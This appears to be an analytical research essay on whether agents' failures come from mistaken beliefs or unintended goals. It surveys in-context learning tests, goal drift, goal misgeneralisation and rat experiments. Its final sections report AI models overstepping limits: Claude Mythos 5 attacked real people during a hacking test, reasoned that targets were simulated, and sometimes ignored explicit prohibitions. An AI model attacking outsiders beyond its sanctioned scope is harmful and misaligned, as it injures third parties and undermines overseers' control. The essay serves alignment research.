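DPT explored five-armed bandits about as well as standard bandit algorithms. The researchers also tested it in dark ten-by-ten rooms, each with a hidden goal that was absent from its training. Given records of random behaviour with an average return of 1.1, it achieved a return of 61.5. These experiments measured returns and didn't check whether the order of the evidence mattered.

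The proof also assumes that whoever chose the recorded actions knew no more about the task than the record shows. If an expert who knows the task chose them, the actions are evidence about the task. Suppose the expert pulls the better of two arms 80% of the time. Three pulls of arm 1 are then 64-to-1 evidence that it is the better arm, regardless of the rewards. Lee and colleagues trained a second network on records that included expert choices, and it behaved more like a cautious algorithm that avoids poorly tested arms.

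When such a network chooses its own actions, it could mistake its early guesses for an expert's choices. A few pulls of arm 1 could then lead it to infer that arm 1 is best. It would look like an agent that valued repeating its past choices, but it would be repeating them because it had wrongly counted them as evidence.

Later in 2023, *Transformers as Decision Makers* placed DPT in a more general theory of transformers that learn to act by imitating an expert. More recent work combines such pretraining with reinforcement learning. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a transformer first learns to predict the behaviour of agents that pursue a series of subgoals in a grid world. The transformer is not given the subgoals, but linear decoders identified the current one about 50% of the time from its deeper layers, up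 from 30% in earlier ones. The decoded subgoal is an estimate of another agent's goal rather than a goal of the transformer's own.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Language models adapt to examples in their prompts without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether this amounts to Bayesian inference. They used data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian who knows that the order is irrelevant satisfies the martingale property:

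P(Z_{n+1} = z | data) = P(Z_{n+k} = z | data)

Here Z_{n+1} is the next observation and Z_{n+k} is any later one. Suppose every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand. After two heads in three tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.6. If the observer invents the fourth toss by sampling from this prediction, a head raises the probability of heads on the fifth toss to 0.667, and a tail lowers it to 0.5. The average is still 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

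A model that moved to 0.8 after an invented head and to 0.5 after an invented tail would average 0.68, so it would become more confident in heads because of a toss it had made up. Falck and colleagues describe a drug company that has results from 50 patients and uses a language model to fill in 50 more. If the model has this flaw, the invented patients can change the conclusion of the trial.

They tested several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 results from a simulated coin, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when they generated 100 more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task with written records of symptoms and disease. Some failure over long sequences is unsurprising, because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once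 in 100 steps.

A model can pass this test even if its predictions depend on the order of the results. One that always moves its prediction halfway towards the latest result would go from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.3, which again averages 0.6. But starting from 0.5, it would predict heads with probability 0.375 after "heads, tails" and 0.625 after "tails, heads". Failing the test doesn't rule out every kind of Bayesian inference. A Bayesian model that allows for the coin changing, like the slot-machine arm that switches between good and bad, can reasonably predict a different probability of heads for later tosses. The test concerns only the model's predictions, since these tasks involve no rewards.

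Falck and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a different test on six newer open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model received 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov process, with no instructions, and had to work out both the rules of the process and its current state. Its predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear maps from the best layer's activations explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the exact beliefs. Swapping in unrelated beliefs made the predictions much worse, so the models were using this information.

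For most processes and models, the activations contained enough information for better predictions than the model actually made. On four representative processes, the main model was only as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. The researchers also chose 40 processes that the models predicted well, so the results may not hold for others. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of large language models for belief geometries whose form was not known in advance. Both prediction and intervention supported only one candidate.

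### Learning more from wins than from losses

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had a language model, Claude v1.3, choose between slot machines with fixed chances of winning. They described its choices with a simple learning rule:

V ← V + α (r − V)

V is the estimated value of a machine, r is the latest reward, and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. The researchers fitted separate learning rates, and the best fit was 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for results that were worse.

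If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and the estimate starts at 0.5, these rates give 0.84 after "win, loss" and 0.93 after "loss, win". The two histories contain the same evidence, so an agent that actually followed this rule would fail an evidence-matching test. It would also fail the martingale test if it made predictions this way.

The asymmetry depended on who had chosen the machine. When the prompt included the result of the machine Claude hadn't chosen, Claude learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. When the prompt described someone else playing, Claude learned equally from wins and losses. This could suggest that the model's goals included having chosen correctly.

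But Schubert and colleagues found the same three patterns in transformers they trained by meta-RL on similar tasks. These agents were trained only to earn reward, and earned more than Claude did. The researchers conclude that asymmetric updating can be rational in these tasks.

However, a Bayes-optimal agent can't follow the fitted rule exactly, because it would value "win, loss" and "loss, win" equally and the rule doesn't. Either the meta-RL agents weren't quite optimal or the rule misdescribes them. It may misdescribe them because a Bayesian's learning rate falls as evidence accumulates. With the uniform prior, the first result moves the estimate a third of the way towards the observed reward, and the ninth moves it only an eleventh. The rule also has no term for a tendency to repeat earlier choices, so the fit may count that tendency as learning. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that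 some other process could explain the fitted rates. An evidence-matching test would be more direct.

### Goals that shift as the context grows

Language-model agents usually receive their goals in words at the start of the context and then process a lot of other text. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured "goal drift", an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. In one setting, the agent received emails and news stories containing arguments for higher profits but no orders to change its goal. In another, the agent had instructions to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions.

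The main score measures how far an agent's investments fall short of those it makes without such pressure. An agent that puts 60% of its budget into suitable stocks instead of 80% scores 0.2. Under pressure, agents with a simple prompt scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case. In the setting with a temporary goal, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and drift increased with the time spent on that goal.

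This design doesn't distinguish a change in an agent's goal from a change in how it interprets the task. Emails from the fund's stakeholders are evidence of what the fund wants, so an agent that had always aimed to do what its employer wanted could change its investments because it thought the employer had changed its mind. A clearer prompt should help that agent, but it might equally help one whose goals are easily displaced. Arike and colleagues also asked the agents to state their goals at the end of the run. The models that drifted more were more likely to name the wrong goal, which both explanations would predict.

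Further experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest that the agents drifted partly by imitating their earlier replies. When the researchers replaced the temporary-goal phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they restored the phase but replaced the agents' replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies, even though the strings reflected no goal. An agent that copied them couldn't trade, and the score counted this as drift. The researchers consider the result only suggestive because most of the correlations they relied on weren't statistically significant.

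Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. These models hardly drifted under pressure alone, but when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In a second environment, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room, the models recovered more easily.

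One would expect inherited drift if the new model inferred its task from its predecessor's actions, as DPT might from an expert's choices. Much of the text that language models learn from was written by people who knew what they were trying to do, so earlier actions may be good evidence about the task. But a model that simply continued patterns would also inherit the drift, and one that had acquired a new goal might too.

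Some details are evidence against a changed goal. After the temporary phase, many models spent all their new money on stocks that suited the final goal but didn't sell the ones they already held. A model that had adopted the temporary goal should have bought the wrong stocks too. When the prompt explicitly said that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini's drift disappeared, but most other models improved little or not at all. Menon and colleagues suggest that the vaguer prompt may have left models unsure what to do, or let them choose the interpretation they already preferred.

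In another experiment, the researchers let a model pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profits, while the version with reasoning usually switched. They couldn't tell whether the first two models had missed the change or ignored it. Announcing the change would turn this into a form of disclosure test. A model that had inferred its task from its past actions should then switch, while one that had come to value profits might not. A second control could keep the 15 steps in the context but explain that a faulty program had chosen those actions, so they were no longer evidence about the assignment.

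## When a wrong belief looks like an unintended goal

In the goal-drift experiments, an agent that kept pursuing an old goal might have come to value it, or might have misjudged what its employer wanted. The cause is also unclear whenever an agent's use of the past lowers its reward. It may be beliefs suited to different conditions, too little memory, poor training, or a goal that the agent's designers didn't intend.

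### Expecting a changing world

In a simple reaction task, one of two stimuli appears on each trial and the participant presses the matching key. People respond faster and more accurately when a stimulus continues a recent run of repetitions or alternations, often even when the order is random and the run predicts nothing. Yu and Cohen (2009), in *Sequential effects*, explain this as Bayesian inference by someone who expects the world to change. In their model, as Wilder, Jones and Mozer describe it, the person tracks how often stimuli repeat and assumes that rate can change.

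A simplified calculation shows why it matters whether a person expects the rate of repetition to change. Suppose they think the rate is fixed, with every rate equally likely beforehand. After 50 repetitions and 50 alternations, they give the next repetition a probability of 0.5. Recent runs hardly matter by this stage of the experiment, since four more repetitions raise the probability only to 55/106, or about 0.52, and four more alternations would lower it only to about 0.48.

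Suppose the person thinks the sequence behaves like the switching slot-machine arm, with repetitions in place of wins and the same probabilities. Starting from an even belief, four repetitions raise the person's expected chance of another repetition to 0.72, and four alternations lower it to 0.28. These shifts can happen as easily on the thousandth trial as on the tenth.

The participant is wrong about this sequence, but nobody arriving at the laboratory could know that its order was random. An observer who knew this might conclude that the participant liked patterns, when they only wanted to press the right key quickly.

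Limited memory is a rival explanation. In *Resource-Rational Account of Sequential Effects in Human Prediction*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira (2022) attribute the effects to the mental resources needed to hold beliefs, without assuming that people expect change. They built two models that differ in which beliefs take more resources to hold. The editors of *eLife* judged that new experimental data favoured the model in which more precise beliefs take more.

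Researchers can manipulate these causes directly in networks. *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction* suggests making networks imperfect in the way people are by stopping their training early, restricting their size or weights, adding noise, or removing connections. The reverse experiment would help diagnose a biased agent. If the bias disappears when a larger network trains for longer on the same tasks, limited memory or too little training probably caused it. If the bias remains, the agent may have learned it from the tasks.

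### What rats do after an error

Rats also misuse information from the past, and their prior experience could explain why. Molano-Mazón, Shao and colleagues studied rats in a two-choice task where the sequence of correct answers had a pattern they could exploit. The rats quickly learned to use the pattern after a correct choice, but after an error they ignored the evidence they had built up, even though it would still have helped them.

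In a task with two choices, an error is as informative as a success. Suppose the correct side stays the same from one trial to the next with probability 0.8. A rat that chose left and was correct should expect left to be correct again with probability 0.8. If it chose left and was wrong, the correct side must have been the right, so it should expect right to be correct on the next trial with probability 0.8.

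With eight choices, this symmetry disappears. Suppose the correct option again repeats with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes to one of the other seven at random. After a success, the animal can predict the next answer with probability 0.8. After an error, any of the other seven options might have been correct, so its best prediction is right with probability 0.14, barely above the 0.125 for a random guess. An animal used to this environment would lose little by ignoring the pattern after errors.

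*Recurrent networks endowed with structural priors explain suboptimal animal behavior* (Molano-Mazón et al., 2023) tested this idea with recurrent networks. Networks trained only on the rats' task used earlier trials after both successes and errors, and outperformed the rats. Networks first trained on tasks with more than two choices learned to ignore earlier trials after an error, as the rats did.

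Training history explains these networks' behaviour after a failure better than a preference for a fresh start does, because they learned the habit in a setting where it was nearly harmless. An observer who saw only the task with two choices might mistake the habit for such a preference. The explanation is less secure for the rats. The experiment shows that experience with many choices is enough to produce the behaviour, but nobody can inspect a rat's evolutionary past as they can a network's training. Molano, describing later work, says only that the rats' behaviour potentially reflects such priors. Still, the general premise is sound, since animals bring extensive experience to a new task, unlike untrained networks, as Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024) note in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*.

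### The agent that followed a bad partner

An agent's behaviour in a test depends on its training, and in one well-known case the agent had trained only with good partners. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an LSTM agent in a simulated landscape with several coloured spheres. The agent had to visit the spheres in a repeating order that it couldn't see. It always earned a reward of 1 for the first sphere in an episode, then earned 1 for each correct sphere and lost 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, an order chosen at random had a 1 in 12 chance of being correct.

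During training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent. The agent learned to follow the bot and, when the bot disappeared partway through an episode, to continue the same route from memory. It was never rewarded for following, although a separate training objective made it predict where the bot was.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and scored far below random movement. The agent observed its own past reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent also kept following a bot that switched from a correct route to a wrong one halfway through. If a bad bot disappeared, the agent repeated the bot's wrong route alone.

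Shah and colleagues interpret this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. They describe the agent's actual goal as imitating the demonstration, whereas the intended goal was to visit the rewarding spheres. Both goals lead to the same actions when every demonstration is correct.

The other explanation is that the agent sought reward but treated a bad partner as impossible. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe such training as building an approximately Bayes-optimal learner into the network's weights. They also call the failure unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts. A Bayesian whose prior matched that experience would give bad partners a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, so the probability would stay at zero after any number of penalties.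 The agent would have to attribute each penalty to something else, such as its own mistake in entering the wrong sphere.

Even a small prior probability makes a large difference. Suppose the agent thinks 5% of partners are bad. Suppose also that an agent following an expert enters a wrong sphere one time in ten, while an agent following an anti-expert does so every time, so a penalty is ten times more likely with a bad partner. The odds that the partner is bad start at 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. One penalty multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the agent's belief that the partner is bad to 0.34, and a second raises it to 0.84.

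If p is the belief that the partner is bad, following it to the next sphere earns about

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

on average, ignoring the agent's own slips. This is 0.31 after one penalty and −0.68 after two. An agent that could only follow or stand still should therefore follow after the first penalty and stop after the second. Even with a prior of one in a million, six penalties would make it about as likely as not that the partner was bad. An agent that continued through many more must have had a prior of practically zero, or must never have learned to treat penalties as evidence about its partner.

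These last two possibilities are hard to distinguish. When every partner is an expert, the network gains little from using its rewards to judge them, so it may not learn to. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron that was active while the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it received there. Other parts of the memory may still have recorded the rewards. Comparing the agent's memory states after a reward and after a penalty would show whether they did.

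The agent repeated the wrong route after its partner had gone, which counts against one simple version of the goal explanation, that the agent only wanted to be near its partner. The behavior still fits either a goal of copying demonstrations or a belief that the demonstrated order was correct.

Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish a wrong belief from an unintended goal. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs well at the corresponding task, whether or not it represents or desires the goal internally. By this standard, a reward-seeking Bayesian agent with no concept of bad partners has the goal of imitating, because it imitates well and collects few rewards. The label accurately describes what the agent did, but doesn't show that it would have imitated a partner it knew to be wrong.

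The definition requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, at least after a little extra tuning. This agent may not meet that requirement. It couldn't solve the task when no bot was present, so even if it had recognised the bad partner, it might not have known how to find the order alone. However, an agent trained only in small, flat worlds eventually learned to work out the order by experiment, which suggests the ability was within reach. Lack of this ability also doesn't fully explain the failure, because the agent would have earned more by standing still than by following the bad partner.

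Another of Shah and colleagues' examples is harder to explain by a mistaken belief. In a grid world, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields as protection against monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. It saw the whole grid at every step, so it could tell that no monsters were left. A false belief could explain its behaviour only if it expected more monsters to arrive. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

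### A training change that could separate the explanations

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy. This would probably fix the behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether a wrong belief or an unintended goal had caused it. Bad partners in training would teach the agent that such partners exist, and they would also lower the reward earned by an agent whose goal is imitation.

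Shah and colleagues' replication of an earlier video game experiment has the same ambiguity. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level ran to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make an agent collect coins elsewhere too. The first agent's goal may have been to reach the end, or it may have expected its reward there.

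A better experiment would train several agents with different shares of bad partners and measure how soon each agent stops following. If a penalty is again ten times as likely with a bad partner as with a good one, a belief tracker that can either follow or stand still should behave as shown below.

| Share of bad partners in training | Belief after one penalty | After two | After three | Stops following after |
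|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 | Three penalties |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.98 | Two penalties |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.996 | One penalty |

An agent that ignored its beliefs about the partner would not show this pattern, and one with mixed motives would show a shifted version. If such an agent valued following at an extra 0.9 per sphere, it would stop only when its belief exceeded 0.95, which takes one more penalty in each of the last three rows. But an agent that underestimated the odds of a bad partner by a factor of ten would also wait for one more penalty.

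The experimenter can separate these two agents by letting the penalties continue until neither could reasonably doubt that the partner is bad, and then reducing each penalty from 1 to 0.1. The agent that had only underestimated the odds still loses by following, so it stays away. The agent that likes following now gains a net 0.8 per sphere and should start following again. Both agents would first need to experience penalties of different sizes in episodes without a partner, so that the small penalty wasn't new to them.

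*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contains a related idea for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. A better model should help an agent that fails because its model is wrong. But if the part that scores outcomes is wrong, a better model could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. The partner-following agent has no separate model to replace, so experimenters would have to change its beliefs through its training or observations.

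### Telling a model that its target is real

With a language model, an experimenter can try to correct a belief by adding text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026, when it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to attack the maintainer of a software project who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

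The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so a mistaken belief was an obvious possible cause. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers did not yet know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

The source of the false belief was clearer in other incidents that year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet. The testers had supplied the false belief, whereas Mythos 5 had reached its conclusion about the maintainer without being told.

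Suppose an agent values completing its task at 2 and counts harming a real person as a loss of 10. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that its target is real, the expected loss is 1, so it attacks. If new information raises this probability to 95%, the expected loss is 9.5, so it stops. A second agent, which counts the same harm as a loss of 1, attacks even when it is certain that the target is real. The two agents act alike until someone corrects their belief, as in the disclosure test.

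In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let some copies of the model continue the task and asked others about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

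After about four such edits, most of the model's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But the copies that continued the task attacked as often as before, and with 16 edits they attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest mistaken-belief explanation, that the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. The prohibition's effect also makes it unlikely that the model was just ignoring the summary. But the prohibition could have worked without changing any belief about the maintainer, since an agent that cared little about harm might still obey a direct order.

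A more complicated mistake remains possible. Different copies of the model answered the questions and carried out the attacks, and a model may draw on different information when answering a question than when deep in a task. In some replays, the attacking model still wrote that the maintainer was simulated, despite edits that it had evidently read but not accepted. If nearly all the hacking exercises in its training were simulated, it might discount contrary evidence for much the same reason that the partner-following agent discounted its penalties. Järviniemi and colleagues had too little information about the training to test this.

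The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so finding it should not have changed the model's belief.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the drive to complete the task biases the model's conclusions. If so, the false belief is partly a product of the goal,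 and supplying better facts won't reliably correct it.

A model that strongly expects targets to be simulated could also make one-sided errors, because it may interpret neutral details as support for that expectation. Its growing confidence could come from treating its own earlier notes as independent evidence, as the imitation-trained transformers might do with their early guesses. Neither possibility would make the model's behaviour safe, but they would need different remedies.

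Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question, since just three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm, so many attacks went ahead without the model raising the question. Some of these models may have had a correct belief but not used it when choosing how to act.

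In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs. When it held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles. Claude Opus 5 attempted that stage in 1% of runs, and when it held back, it mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A difference in how much weight the two models give to harm fits this contrast better than a difference in what they believe about their targets. The lower rates of newer Anthropic models are harder to interpret because those models more often suspected that the exercise was testing their conduct.

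The replays also took place in a simulation, so a model that called its target simulated was technically right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it showed too much awareness of this. They think Mythos 5 showed too little awareness to undermine their main findings, but they base that judgment on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced its actions.

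A further experiment could ask the model during the task, just before it acts, whether the maintainer is real, and keep the answer in its context. If the model wrote that the maintainer was a real person and then attacked, it would be hard to argue that one copy believed this and a different copy attacked. The question might change the model's behaviour by drawing attention to the harm, so some copies should answer an unrelated question at the same point. If only the question about the maintainer prevented attacks, the model would seem to have had the right belief but failed to use it.
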